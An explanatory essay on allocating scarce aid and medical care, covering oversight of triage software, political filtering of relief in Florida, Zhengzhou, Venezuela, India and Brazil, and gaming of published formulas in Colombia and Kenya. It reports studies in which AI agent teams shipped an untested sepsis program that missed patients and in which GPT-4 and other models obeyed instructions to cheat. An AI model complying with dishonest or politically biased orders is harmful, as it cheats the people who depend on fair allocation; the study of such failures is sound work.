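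Stanford also had human oversight, at least on paper. An anonymous resident told NPR, in a story carried by NHPR, that people had reviewed the results several times, but that no department head or chief resident took part. If she was right, people reviewed the whole list and still missed the problem. Someone who reads 5,000 names one at a time may find nothing odd about any of them, because the fault was in who was missing. A count of recipients by job title would have revealed it in minutes.

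### Which remedies are likely to work?

Reviewing the riskiest cases first takes little extra work, and Arslan's simulation supports it, though under favourable conditions. When two identical patients get different outcomes, often one of them has been refused, so checking refusals first will tend to find such pairs. In a severe shortage, however, nearly every decision is a refusal. WFP reaches one in ten people in need in Somalia, so checking refusals first there would put nine tenths of the cases at the front of the queue and hardly change the order. The method also leaves until last any case in which someone wrongly got aid through connections.

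Random audits would cover that blind spot. The two reviewers in the earlier example could set aside four of their 40 hourly reviews for randomly chosen cases. Over ten hours they would check 40 decisions, and if 6% of all decisions were biased, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. So few cases could not show whether the true rate was 3% or 10%, so the audit could alert reviewers to bias but not measure how common it was. Bias is also hard to recognise in a single real case, because there is no otherwise identical patient for comparison. An agency could add matched pairs of invented cases to the software's queue, as long as they never used up real beds or food. Good evidence on random audits in emergencies is hard to find, and the case for them rests mostly on calculations like this one.

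Every system also needs a default for when no reviewer is free. If cases wait, the backlog in the example grows by 80 an hour. After six hours it stands at 480, which would take the reviewers another 12 hours to clear even if no new cases came in. For someone who needs a bed that night, a wait this long amounts to a refusal. If the software's decision takes effect automatically, nobody waits, but oversight disappears during the surge.

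A better default is often the one whose mistakes are easier to undo. An aid agency with some food in reserve can hand over a parcel now and check the family's details next week. In Copenhagen, sending a full cardiac arrest response on every warning would have added 1,519 ambulance dispatches over 16 months, an increase of 2.7%, and led to 54 more arrests being recognized. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognized, which may well be worthwhile on a quiet night but not when other callers are waiting for those ambulances. For ventilators, there may be no default that is easy to undo, because giving one to a patient even provisionally means denying it to another. A hospital should still choose the default in advance, since otherwise whoever configures the software will choose it.

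The best experimental evidence for naming one responsible person comes from teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping average spending to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 people, so the models had to decide which goal to give up.

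A model working alone usually protected the patients better than a team of one manager and eight programmers all running on that model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone model's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Each agent in a team did its own part, but the agents less often tested the finished program on real data and were less likely to fix it when they saw it missing patients. These two behaviours statistically accounted for most of the gap.

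Teams caught the most cases when one agent was safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. The share of cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher than for the ordinary team. Appointing a lead without the written requirements worked less consistently. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible.

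These results may not carry over to a human control room, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, which were building software and had no queue of cases. The safer programs were also safer because they treated more people and overspent, which a hospital that has run out of beds cannot do. Still, the teams' failure closely resembles the one at Stanford, where many people apparently looked at the list and nobody made sure that it made sense as a whole. Naming a responsible person would only decide in advance who gets blamed, unless that person had the power to stop the system and enough time to use it.

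Of the possible remedies, rehearsal would most clearly have prevented the Stanford failure. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have emailed staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, then looked at who ranked highest. This would have taken a day or two, so the usual objection that an emergency leaves no time for checks is weak here. AIhub's *Use of AI to fight COVID-19 risks harming "disadvantaged groups", experts warn* (2021) quotes Cambridge researchers who warned that relaxing ethical checks on AI in a crisis could do harm that outlasts the crisis.

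A fuller drill would run old or invented cases through the system at three times the normal rate, with some fields left blank and some errors planted. Staff would record how many cases they reached, how many planted errors they caught and what happened to the cases nobody opened. There is little direct evidence that such drills improve allocation. But an agency that has never run one doesn't know what share of cases its staff can review in a surge, and will probably learn this during a real emergency, from people it has turned away.

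## Can allocation be filtered by politics, and do algorithms make that easier?

Officials have often allocated relief for political reasons, mostly without algorithms. Digital systems can make this easier because a few people with database access can do what once required many willing helpers. A fixed formula can make it harder by preventing politicians from deciding doubtful cases themselves, but only if they can't ignore the formula or falsify its data.

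### Four ways to favour supporters

Suppose a flooded town has food for 400 of its 1,000 households, and the mayor wants it to go to political supporters. The most blatant method is a rule openly based on political status, such as "party members first". Few governments would put that in writing, since anyone who read it could object.

The mayor could instead use a proxy, a neutral-looking trait that tracks political support. If most people east of the river voted for the mayor, the rule could put homes east of the river first. Proxies are hard to judge because the same trait can also be a legitimate reason for priority. If the east bank flooded worse, the same rule would be right even though it favours supporters.

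Another method is to leave a fair rule in place but apply it selectively, with staff delivering to supporters on the first day and finding reasons to delay everyone else. The mayor can also act before the rule applies, by controlling who gets onto the register or whether the town officially has an emergency. If clerks register only 600 of 1,000 households, even a perfect ranking of those 600 won't help the other 400.

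A matched-pair test that changed only a household's party would catch a rule that uses party affiliation directly. It would miss a rule that uses location as a proxy for party, because the household's address would stay the same. It would also miss slow deliveries and a rigged register, because both arise outside the software.

### The homes that a FEMA crew skipped

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs disaster relief for the US government. After Hurricane Milton struck Florida in October 2024, FEMA sent crews door to door to help survivors apply for aid. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Complaint for Disciplinary Action* (2025), one crew leader in Highlands County told her crew to avoid homes with campaign signs for Donald Trump, then a candidate for president. Four days later, she repeated the instruction in a written message that said to "avoid homes advertising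 Trump". Five crew members recorded that they had skipped homes for this reason.

FEMA crews may pass over a home that looks dangerous, for example because of a loose dog or a "shoot on sight" sign, but a campaign sign is not a valid reason. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates misconduct by federal employees, found no reports of danger at homes with Trump signs in the county, and noted that the crew leader gave the first instruction before the crew had visited anyone. She has since said that her team avoided only homes that had a Trump sign and another sign of hostility, according to Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*. Her written message did not mention a second sign. FEMA fired her that November.

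The complaint accuses her of breaking the Hatch Act, a law that Congress passed in 1939 partly because politicians had been manipulating relief money. AI made none of the decisions in this case. The only software that mattered was the survey program in which crews logged their visits.

In August 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees FEMA, reported that a FEMA crew had skipped 11 homes because of Trump signs. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, FEMA crews canvassed 744,288 homes and other sites and made no contact at 555,374 of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs*. FEMA did not require crews to explain why they skipped a home.

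Auditors could identify the 11 homes only because crew members had chosen to record the reason. Wheeler's *Daily Wire Bombshell Leads To Report Finding FEMA Illegally Skipped Trump Supporters’*, published by the conservative outlet that broke the story, quotes the inspector general's finding that crews logged the homes under general categories such as "Private Property". Trump's name appeared only in the notes field. If another crew had skipped a home for the same reason and left the notes blank, the home's record would have looked like hundreds of thousands of others.

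The count of 11 homes is therefore a minimum. Deanne Criswell, who led FEMA at the time, told reporters that 11 homes out of more than 744,000 visits made her more confident that the incident was isolated. It may well have been, but the ratio is weak evidence of that, because the records could not have included a crew that didn't report what it did.

### Was it one crew or the whole agency?

Two earlier investigations had reached different conclusions about this. The first began under President Biden and ended under President Trump. Cohen, in *An investigation into FEMA didn’t fit Trump’s narrative*, reports that investigators screened tens of thousands of records and found no evidence of a systemic problem or of orders from FEMA's leaders. Cameron Hamilton, whom the Trump administration had put in charge of FEMA, reported this result to Congress.

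DHS then opened a second investigation. In October 2025 the DHS Privacy Office concluded that FEMA had broken the Privacy Act by recording people's political beliefs, and that workers had used this information to skip homes. It found that the practice went back at least to Hurricane Ida in 2021. Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, said employees had "systematically" refused to visit homes with signs they disagreed with.

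The second report's numbers are much less dramatic. The Washington Times (2025) counts 102 potential violations in four years, of which only 15% involved pro-Trump messages and more than 80% concerned guns. A gun sign can express a political view, but it can also be a reason to stay away, and FEMA's practice allowed crews to avoid houses where residents threatened to shoot them. If Republicans put up more of these signs than Democrats do, the signs are a proxy for politics, and even a rule meant only to protect crews would skip more Republicans.

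The Privacy Office also found that the problem grew in election years. It counted 3 cases in 2021, 22 in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 68 in 2024. But these counts don't account for how many homes crews visited each year, and two hurricanes hit Florida within two weeks in 2024.

It is also unclear how much harm the crews did. They helped people apply for relief but didn't hand it out, and most survivors now apply online or by phone. The House Oversight Committee's *DHS Inspector General Finds FEMA Employees Violated the Law by Skipping Homes* (2026) nonetheless quotes the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, as saying that FEMA employees had been "withholding disaster relief". Criswell said FEMA sent staff back to the Florida neighbourhoods. The Washington Times reports that someone eventually visited the homes in the privacy review too, but Cohen reports that this remains unclear. Some people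 probably got help later than their neighbours, and a few may never have learned what they could claim.

The evidence fits neither account well. Crews broke the rules in more than one disaster, so the problem went beyond one crew leader, but nobody has found an order from above or a large group of people who lost aid. A better answer may no longer be possible. The inspector general asked for records from other disasters in March 2025, and FEMA was slow to provide them. That September the contractor shut down the system that held them because Noem had not acted on FEMA's request to renew its funding.

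The Privacy Office wants FEMA to replace free-text notes with dropdown menus. This would stop crews from recording people's beliefs, which a later crew, or a program that plans its route, could use to decide whom to visit. But it would also have hidden from auditors why the 11 homes were skipped, because a crew member would have chosen "Private Property" from the menu. If FEMA adopts the menus, it should also send someone to a random sample of skipped homes to check whether the recorded reason is true.

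FEMA has stopped its door-to-door visits. Staff now help people at fixed sites, which state and local officials choose using data. This prevents crew leaders from skipping houses, but it lets those officials influence which survivors have to travel furthest.

### Who gets a disaster declaration?

Before FEMA can offer most kinds of aid, the president has to declare a major disaster. Federal criteria guide this decision, but the president makes the final call. *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid and denying Democratic states* (Lieb and Wildeman, 2026), an Associated Press analysis, compares how often presidents have approved requests since 1989.

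| Requests from | Approved in Trump's second term | Approved in Obama's second term |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors | 80% | 79% |
| Democratic governors | about 60% | 87% |
| States that voted for the president | more than 75% | same as states that voted against him |
| States that voted against the president | less than 50% | same as states that voted for him |

No other president in the analysis had such a wide gap between states that supported him and states that did not. In his first term, Trump approved a larger share of requests from states that opposed him. White House spokesperson Abigail Jackson replied that "there is no politicization" in his decisions and that he reviews requests more thoroughly than earlier administrations did.

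Again, people made these decisions, not AI. The approval rates alone can't show why Democratic-led states were turned down more often. If those states had asked for help with smaller disasters, an impartial president would also have denied them more often. The numbers are also fairly small, with about 65 approvals and a little over two dozen denials. Four of the denials went to Democratic states that had asked for help after the same February snowstorm, so a single judgement about that storm could have noticeably widened the gap.

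A fairer test would compare the president's decisions with FEMA's recommendations. Cohen describes three cases. Trump approved $2.5 million for Missouri after speaking to its Republican governor, although the damage was below FEMA's threshold and the agency had recommended denial. He turned down Maryland and Washington, both led by Democrats, although their damage was far above the threshold and FEMA had recommended approval. These cases are better evidence than the overall rates because they roughly account for damage, but three examples picked by a reporter are not a representative sample. If the government published every recommendation beside the final decision, anyone could check whether the overrides favoured one party.

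A president could also punish a state by approving its request late, which the approval rate would not show. Trump's approvals have taken a month and a half on average, compared with about three weeks in his first term and less than two weeks under every president from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama. Lieb and Wildeman don't compare waiting times by party, so it isn't known whether states have been punished this way.

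### Red codes for bank protesters

Officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a digital health system to stop a protest in June 2022. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to enter public places, and red codes were meant for infected people and their close contacts. After four banks in Henan province blocked withdrawals, customers travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings found that their codes had turned red.

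The city's discipline watchdog found that two senior officials in the pandemic command had decided to give depositors red codes and that three others had carried out the decision, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. The officials gave red codes to 1,317 people. The finding contradicted two local explanations. Local staff had blamed database errors, according to media reports cited by Global Times, and a district office had said the codes went only to people who had not reported their arrival three days in advance (Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022)).

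The officials were restricting movement, not handing out food or medicine, and nothing in the watchdog's published findings suggests that an AI system picked the targets. The rule was reasonable for a pandemic, and nobody rewrote it. Officials entered false information so that the rule produced the result they wanted. An aid register could be abused in the same way.

Falsifying the codes was efficient because hardly anyone else had to agree to it. A guard who turned away a depositor with a red code would have thought he was enforcing a health rule. The Florida crew knew why they were skipping a house, so any of them could object. False data are also easy to explain away as a mistake, since databases do contain errors. If only one depositor's code had turned red, people would probably have believed the story about a glitch.

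The authorities punished all five officials within about a week of the first reports, according to Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). In July, however, more depositors found their codes had turned red, and many said the codes went green again as soon as they called the city's hotline (Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022)). It is unclear who or what turned the codes red the second time.

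### Food boxes in Venezuela

Venezuela's government has sold subsidised food boxes through its CLAP programme since 2016. The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, cites a university survey in which 81.7% of households received them in 2025. The boxes reached 87% of households in extreme poverty and 63% of households that were not poor. Missing 13% of the poorest households is a low exclusion error by the standards of aid programmes, but it comes from giving boxes to most households. The survey doesn't show how many of the households left out had lost their boxes for political reasons.

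The government linked the boxes to a digital platform called Patria and to the "homeland card", an identity card with a QR code. To keep their benefits, people have to update their personal details and answer surveys. The platform collects data on their banking and their relationships with relatives and neighbours. Its website is registered to the ruling party, not to a government agency. In the 2018 presidential election, booths where people had to renew the card stood next to polling stations, according to a study by Michael Penfold for the Wilson Center.

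Sources disagree about whether the card is compulsory. EUAA reports that people need it to get a food box. Rodríguez (2024), in *How Clientelism Works*, found that households were encouraged, but not required, to register. If the card is compulsory, whoever controls the register can cut off a family without giving a reason.

Much of the filtering that witnesses describe did not depend on the homeland card. Local committees distribute the boxes, and pro-government organisations appoint most of their members. Each distributor serves at most 15 families, and so tends to know who goes to which rally. One committee member defended putting supporters first when food ran short, saying "if we have to prioritize, we prioritize". The programme's national coordinator called accusations of political bias "a complete lie". Yet at a campaign rally in 2018, President Nicolás Maduro suggested a prize for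 people who voted with their homeland card, and described the exchange as "You give, I give." He later backed away from the idea.

Political favouritism is hard to prove from data on who receives aid. Suppose a government offers a box of aid to 100 supporters and 100 opponents in exchange for a promise to vote for it. All the supporters accept, because they planned to vote for it anyway, but only 40 opponents do. Supporters then make up 71% of the recipients, even though everyone got the same offer. The offer is still political, but the 71% doesn't show that the government singled out its own side.

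A government that wants to win an election also has little reason to spend food on people who will vote for it anyway. Rodríguez models this with a scale of political positions. If the government stands at 0 and the opposition at 1, a voter at position *v* who has the government in power instead of the opposition loses

*v*² − (1 − *v*)².

The loss is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 for a moderate opponent at 0.6 and 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80 for a firm opponent at 0.9. A food box worth 0.30 on the same scale would win over the moderate but not the firm opponent, and would be wasted on a supporter at 0.2.

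Rodríguez tested this with an unexpected election. In November 2021 the opposition appeared to have won the governorship of Barinas state, but the Supreme Court annulled the vote and ordered a new one for January. The neighbouring state of Apure had no second election, so Rodríguez used it to estimate what would have happened in Barinas without one. Compared with people in Apure, voters in Barinas became more likely to receive food boxes, and the increase was larger for moderate opponents and supporters of third parties. The opposition still won the January election by 14 points.

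This is better evidence than a simple comparison of supporters and opponents, and it means such a comparison could miss political filtering altogether. An auditor would also need to check whether aid rises before elections and whether undecided voters get more of it. Data like Patria's could, in principle, help a government find those voters more accurately than neighbours can. Rodríguez's study doesn't show that Venezuela's government used Patria this way.

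### Does a formula leave less room for politics?

Studies of drought relief suggest that politicians use discretion for political ends even when guidelines exist. *The Politics of Drought Relief* (Tarquinio, 2020) examined three states in southern India, where relief partly followed environmental measures of drought but the state governments did not keep strictly to the national guidelines. Areas were more likely to get relief if the ruling party faced stronger competition there, and less likely if they were politically aligned with that party. As in Barinas, the governments seem to have spent more where votes were in doubt.

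In Brazil the bias was in the opposite direction. Boffa, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2024) studied close municipal elections, where chance largely decides which party wins, so towns on either side of the result are otherwise similar. Before mayoral elections, political alignment raised a town's chance of receiving drought aid by 18.1 percentage points, roughly doubling it. It had no such effect before presidential elections.

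The Brazilian bias also appeared only when the drought was moderate. In very dry or very wet places, political alignment made no difference, presumably because the right decision was obvious. Similarly, mentioning a caller's or suspect's identity affected the language models' ratings of emergency calls most when the urgency was unclear.

A hypothetical example shows how much politics can influence decisions about doubtful cases. A minister has relief for 35 of 100 districts. Twenty are in severe drought, 50 are clearly fine, and 30 are doubtful. The minister's allies run half the districts in each group. The minister helps all 20 severe districts, then gives the remaining relief to the 15 doubtful districts that allies run.

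| | Severe drought | Doubtful | Clearly fine | Total helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts run by allies | 10 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Other districts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 25 | 10 of 50 |

Politically allied districts were two and a half times as likely to receive relief. The minister could still defend each decision separately, because every district in severe drought got help and no undeserving district did.

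A formula that ranked the doubtful districts by rainfall would stop this, even if it weren't very accurate. As long as its errors were unrelated to politics, each side would get about half of the 15 places. A lottery among the 30 doubtful districts would work equally well. This is another reason to draw lots near the cut-off, besides fairness and uncertain predictions.

A formula limits political influence only if politicians have to follow it. India had national guidelines and the United States has federal criteria, but politicians in both countries could depart from them. Politicians can also choose a formula that suits them or corrupt its data, as happened in Zhengzhou. Applicants may learn to game a score once it is public.

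A binding formula also rules out good exceptions, such as help for a district whose main well has collapsed. Officials should probably be able to make such exceptions, but they should have to publish each one and the reason for it, so that others can count how many went to political allies. Discretion isn't always partisan. Rodríguez cites a study by Chen that found no evidence that FEMA favoured Republicans when it distributed hurricane aid in Florida under President George W. Bush.

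### Software that carries out the order

Some people told to carry out an unfair order may refuse or report it. Members of the Florida crew started to report their leader's instruction within two days. That safeguard is far from perfect, since at least five of the 11 crew members obeyed. But if officials replace aid workers with a database or a points table, they lose people who might have refused or reported such an order.

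Language models are a partial exception, because developers train them to decline some requests. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether language models would decline to cheat. In one task, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. In another, they earned money and had to report it for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. Some participants wrote instructions for either other people or a language model to do the reporting. The people could earn a bonus for following the instructions.

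*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports how often people and GPT-4 obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Nearly all the people and machines obeyed instructions to be honest.

| Task | People who obeyed | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
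| Reporting income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Other models were similar. In the die-roll task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

The researchers also found that people cheat more when they don't have to spell it out. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. An official who would never write "supporters first" might likewise feel comfortable telling a system to "prioritise stable communities" and letting it determine which communities those are.

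Specific warnings to the models helped more than general ones about fairness and integrity. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions. This remedy is awkward for political filtering because someone would have to think of each abuse in advance, and whoever runs the system, possibly the same government that wants to favour its supporters, would have to add the ban.

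These experiments tested cheating for small sums of money, not withholding aid, and all four models are now old. Both people and models might refuse far more often if they were told to let a family go hungry. But a political order can look reasonable. The Florida instruction appeared in a list of safety advice, and a model given the same list might not have noticed anything wrong. Neither these results nor the tests of models' own political preferences show what a current model would do if an official told it to drop opposition voters from a food list.

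Researchers could directly and cheaply test whether a model would help filter aid by politics. They could give it the same list of households several times, each with a different instruction: one naming a party, one using a neighbourhood as a proxy, one setting a vague goal, and one giving a false safety reason. They could then count how often the model refused, warned someone or quietly complied. Running the same test on aid workers would also be sensible.

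Even a model that always refused would give limited protection, because an official could sort the list by party in a spreadsheet. Records may be more useful. Köbis and colleagues note that giving orders to machines may leave more evidence than giving them to people, and in Florida a chat message and a notes field settled what had happened. But the agency under investigation controlled those records, and its parent department let the contract for the system lapse before auditors could check other disasters. An allocation system's logs would be much better evidence if someone outside the government kept a copy.

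## How much of the rule should be made public?

An agency should usually publish the aim of an allocation, the criteria and the results for different groups, and keep recipients' personal data private. Whether to publish the exact weights is a harder question, because they let outsiders check a decision but also show people which answers to change. After Colombian officials learned the formula for a poverty score, a suspicious number of people scored just low enough to qualify for benefits. In an experiment in Kenya, publishing the weights made a standard formula's errors 23% larger, compared with 9% for a formula designed to withstand disclosure.

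### What each audience needs

| Information | Who most needs it | Main risk of releasing it more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Aim, such as feeding the poorest first | Everyone | Very little |
| Criteria, such as family size or owning a car | Everyone | People hide or misreport those traits |
| Exact weights | Auditors and courts, sometimes the public | People work out which answers to change |
| Data about a household | That household, its caseworker, auditors | Theft, attack or stigma |
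| Reasons for one decision | The applicant and whoever hears the appeal | Applicants compare reasons and deduce the weights |
| Override records | Auditors and courts, with totals for the public | Details identify individual families |
| Results by group | Everyone | Small groups are easy to identify |

Frontline staff need the criteria too, as well as a list of what the formula ignores.

An agency can't easily give people exact reasons while keeping the weights secret. In the earlier example of a proxy means test, a family with a car scored $91 and the same family without one scored $66. Two neighbours who differed only in this way could compare scores and learn that a car adds $25. A formula with 20 traits and a starting value has 21 unknown numbers, so 21 sufficiently different families could in principle work out all of them by pooling their scores. To hide the weights, the agency has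 to give vaguer reasons, such as "your car counted against you".

Disclosure helps people contest mistakes. *Sentencia T-159/23* (Corte Constitucional, 2023), a ruling by Colombia's constitutional court, describes claimants who were left out of a cash programme in 2020. Some said that nobody had ever interviewed them for the poverty register. Others said that their scores, which were above 30, no longer reflected their situation. People can make the second complaint only if they know their score and what it is supposed to measure.

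Disclosure also makes favouritism easier to spot. If villagers know that owning a car counts against a family, they will notice when the mayor's cousin, who has two, collects a food parcel. They would have no more reason to question that parcel than any other if they knew only that "the computer decided". FEMA crews' unexplained decisions to skip some homes were hard to investigate for the same reason.

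Secrecy can also cause rumours. De Soye and Saghir (2026), in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting*, describe a study of cash aid in Lebanon in which researchers held 12 focus groups with 150 Lebanese and Syrian participants. The researchers had expected to write mainly about false rumours on social media, but they concluded that the main cause of misinformation was the secrecy of the proxy means test. Even people who received aid thought the selection was inconsistent or a matter of luck.

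We can't tell from focus groups whether publishing the formula would have restored trust, and it may not have. De Soye and Saghir cite an evaluation which found that about 90% of refugee households in Lebanon counted as "severely vulnerable", so the formula was poor at distinguishing between them. If nine families in ten are about equally poor, even an honest explanation of why one got cash and its neighbour did not will sound arbitrary. That is a good reason to choose a simpler rule or a lottery, but not to hide the formula.

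### What happened when Colombian officials learned the formula

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a national proxy means test called SISBEN, which gave families a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the program that calculated the scores, but municipalities did the interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

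*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people. From 1998 there was a sharp drop in the number of people just above a score of 47, and the drop grew over the following years.

This pattern is called *bunching*. Suppose that in an honest register, 1,000 people have each score from 45 to 50. If officials lower the scores of 300 people at each of 48, 49 and 50 by three points, there will be 1,300 people at each score from 45 to 47 and only 700 at each score from 48 to 50. We wouldn't expect poverty to change abruptly at a number the government picked, so the sudden drop suggests that somebody has moved people across the line. The two sides differ by 1,800 people, which means 900 have moved. But an auditor would see 3,900 people just below the line without knowing which 900 don't belong there.

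Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the cliff. The formula's arithmetic doesn't produce it, because the scores from the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers are spread smoothly around 47. They also considered Colombia's 1999 recession, but found no cliff when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score. Interviewers also hadn't moved on to poorer neighbourhoods in a way that could explain the cliff.

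The data also showed cruder signs of cheating. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in one day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but all had a score of 31 and identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to someone else's. Of these, 97% fell below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. In most places the final score matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the total, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it.

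The cheating seems to have been partly political. Camacho and Conover measured competition in mayoral elections as

1 − (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / total votes,

so a value near 1 means a close race. When the previous race had been closer by one standard deviation, or about 18 percentage points, the cliff in the six months before the next election was larger by 0.17 to 0.18 standard deviations. That is a modest effect, but it did not appear in the six months before that, or in the same months of the year before the election. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later.

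Before mayors had the formula, municipalities carried out unusually many interviews around elections. This seems to have been a milder tactic by the mayors, since many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify. As people learned that they needed a low score, interviews became less valuable to them and falsified scores more valuable. The formula was released as this change was happening, so the release may not explain the whole cliff.

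Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some may have been poor people whom the formula had misclassified, in which case the cheating did some good.

Colombia's government gave the formula to the officials who controlled the data, which is different from giving it to the public, although the case is often used as a warning against transparency. Municipalities with more community organisations and newspaper readers had a slightly smaller drop in the number of households at the eligibility cutoff. This suggests that outside scrutiny may have helped, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence of cheating. The safest response would have been to ensure that the same officials did not know the formula, enter the answers and benefit from the result.

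### Building a formula that people can see

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried to design a formula that still works when people know it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks the app offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if it "guessed" from their phone use that they had a high income or some other trait.

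The method starts from what it costs people to change their behaviour. Suppose a formula pays *β* cents for each extra call. A person who would normally make *x*₀ calls can make *x* instead, at a cost in money and trouble of

½ *c* (*x* − *x*₀)²,

where a larger *c* means that calls are harder to fake. The first extra call is cheap and each further one costs more. The person gains most by stopping when another call would cost as much as it pays, which happens at

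*x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*.

The researchers estimated *c* by paying randomly chosen participants to change one habit at a time over several weeks, for example with 12 shillings for each incoming call. Texts were much easier to change than calls, with an estimated *c* of 0.035 for sending a text and 0.480 for making a call.

Under the standard formula for guessing income, participants received 0.625 cents for each call and lost 0.395 cents for each text, because people with higher incomes called more and texted less. According to the model, a typical participant who knew this would make about 1.3 more calls and send about 11 fewer texts, which would make the number of texts a much worse guide to income.

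An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour *x*₀. The robust method chooses the weights that will fit best after people have reacted, by minimising the average of

[*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*₀ + *β*/*c*)]²,

where *y* is the payment the person should get and *α* is a constant. The new formula cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107 cents, which gives people a reason to send only about three fewer. It barely changed the weight on calls.

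Gaming is hard to correct for because some people are better at it than others. If everyone gamed the formula equally, lowering the constant would make up for it. The study estimates that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change their habits as someone at the 10th, so a low number of texts might mean a high income or a talent for gaming. The robust formula therefore relies less on the habits where this difference matters most. Dropping every habit that people can fake would also throw away useful information.

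The researchers then randomly varied which formula participants faced and whether they could see it. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment across all the traits the app tried to guess.

| | Weights secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. When the robust formula was disclosed, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the standard formula kept secret, and about 11% higher than its own error when kept secret. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas could easily be due to chance.

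The participants needed help to understand the weights. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that people in focus groups struggled with decimals, so the app offered "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 shillings per message. It also had sliders that showed how a change in habits would change the payment. An agency that publishes a table of regression coefficients has technically disclosed its formula, but probably only people who are good at gaming it will understand the table.

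An aid agency would probably see different percentages. The app imitated digital lenders popular in Kenya. Phone habits explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so the formula predicted income poorly even when it was secret. Participants had at most a week to react to each challenge, and a family that might lose its food would probably try harder. Payments also rose smoothly with the score, whereas most aid programmes have a cut-off.

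The method also would not have stopped the cheating in Colombia. It works because some habits are harder to change than others, but an official at a keyboard can easily change any answer, so no choice of weights would help.

### When is it worth keeping the weights secret?

Colombia's government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the new system too. In Georgia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that households clustered at a benefit cut-off, which they attribute to the households' own actions rather than those of officials.

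People can also guess which information a rule uses. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites research in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. The newer version describes a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's secret formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

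Secrecy still has some value, since the standard formula in Kenya did better when people couldn't see it. But an agency that relies on secrecy may not notice when people have learned the formula. If it designs the formula as though everyone will eventually know it, a leak will do less damage. It can also estimate in advance how much disclosure would increase errors. The Kenyan researchers' model predicted that publishing the robust formula would raise errors by 9.8%, close to the actual 9.3%. Such an estimate is useful because a trial release to a few people could leak to everyone.

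How much to publish depends on who can change the data. Hospitals can publish their triage points because patients can't easily fake a blood test, and under the Pittsburgh policy a separate team adds up the points. In a single round of aid, an agency can publish the weights after data collection ends, when applicants can no longer change their answers. It would first have to lock the records so that officials couldn't change them either, and the next round would need new safeguards.

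### Making an appeal work in time

An appeal is useful only if people are given a reason they can act on. A family told "Your score was too high" has nothing specific to dispute. If they are told "Our records say that you own a car", they can reply that they sold it in March. If they still own the car but it no longer runs, the record is correct but the formula gives the wrong result. A clerk who can only correct records can't fix that, so someone needs the authority to override the formula and a place on the list to offer the family.

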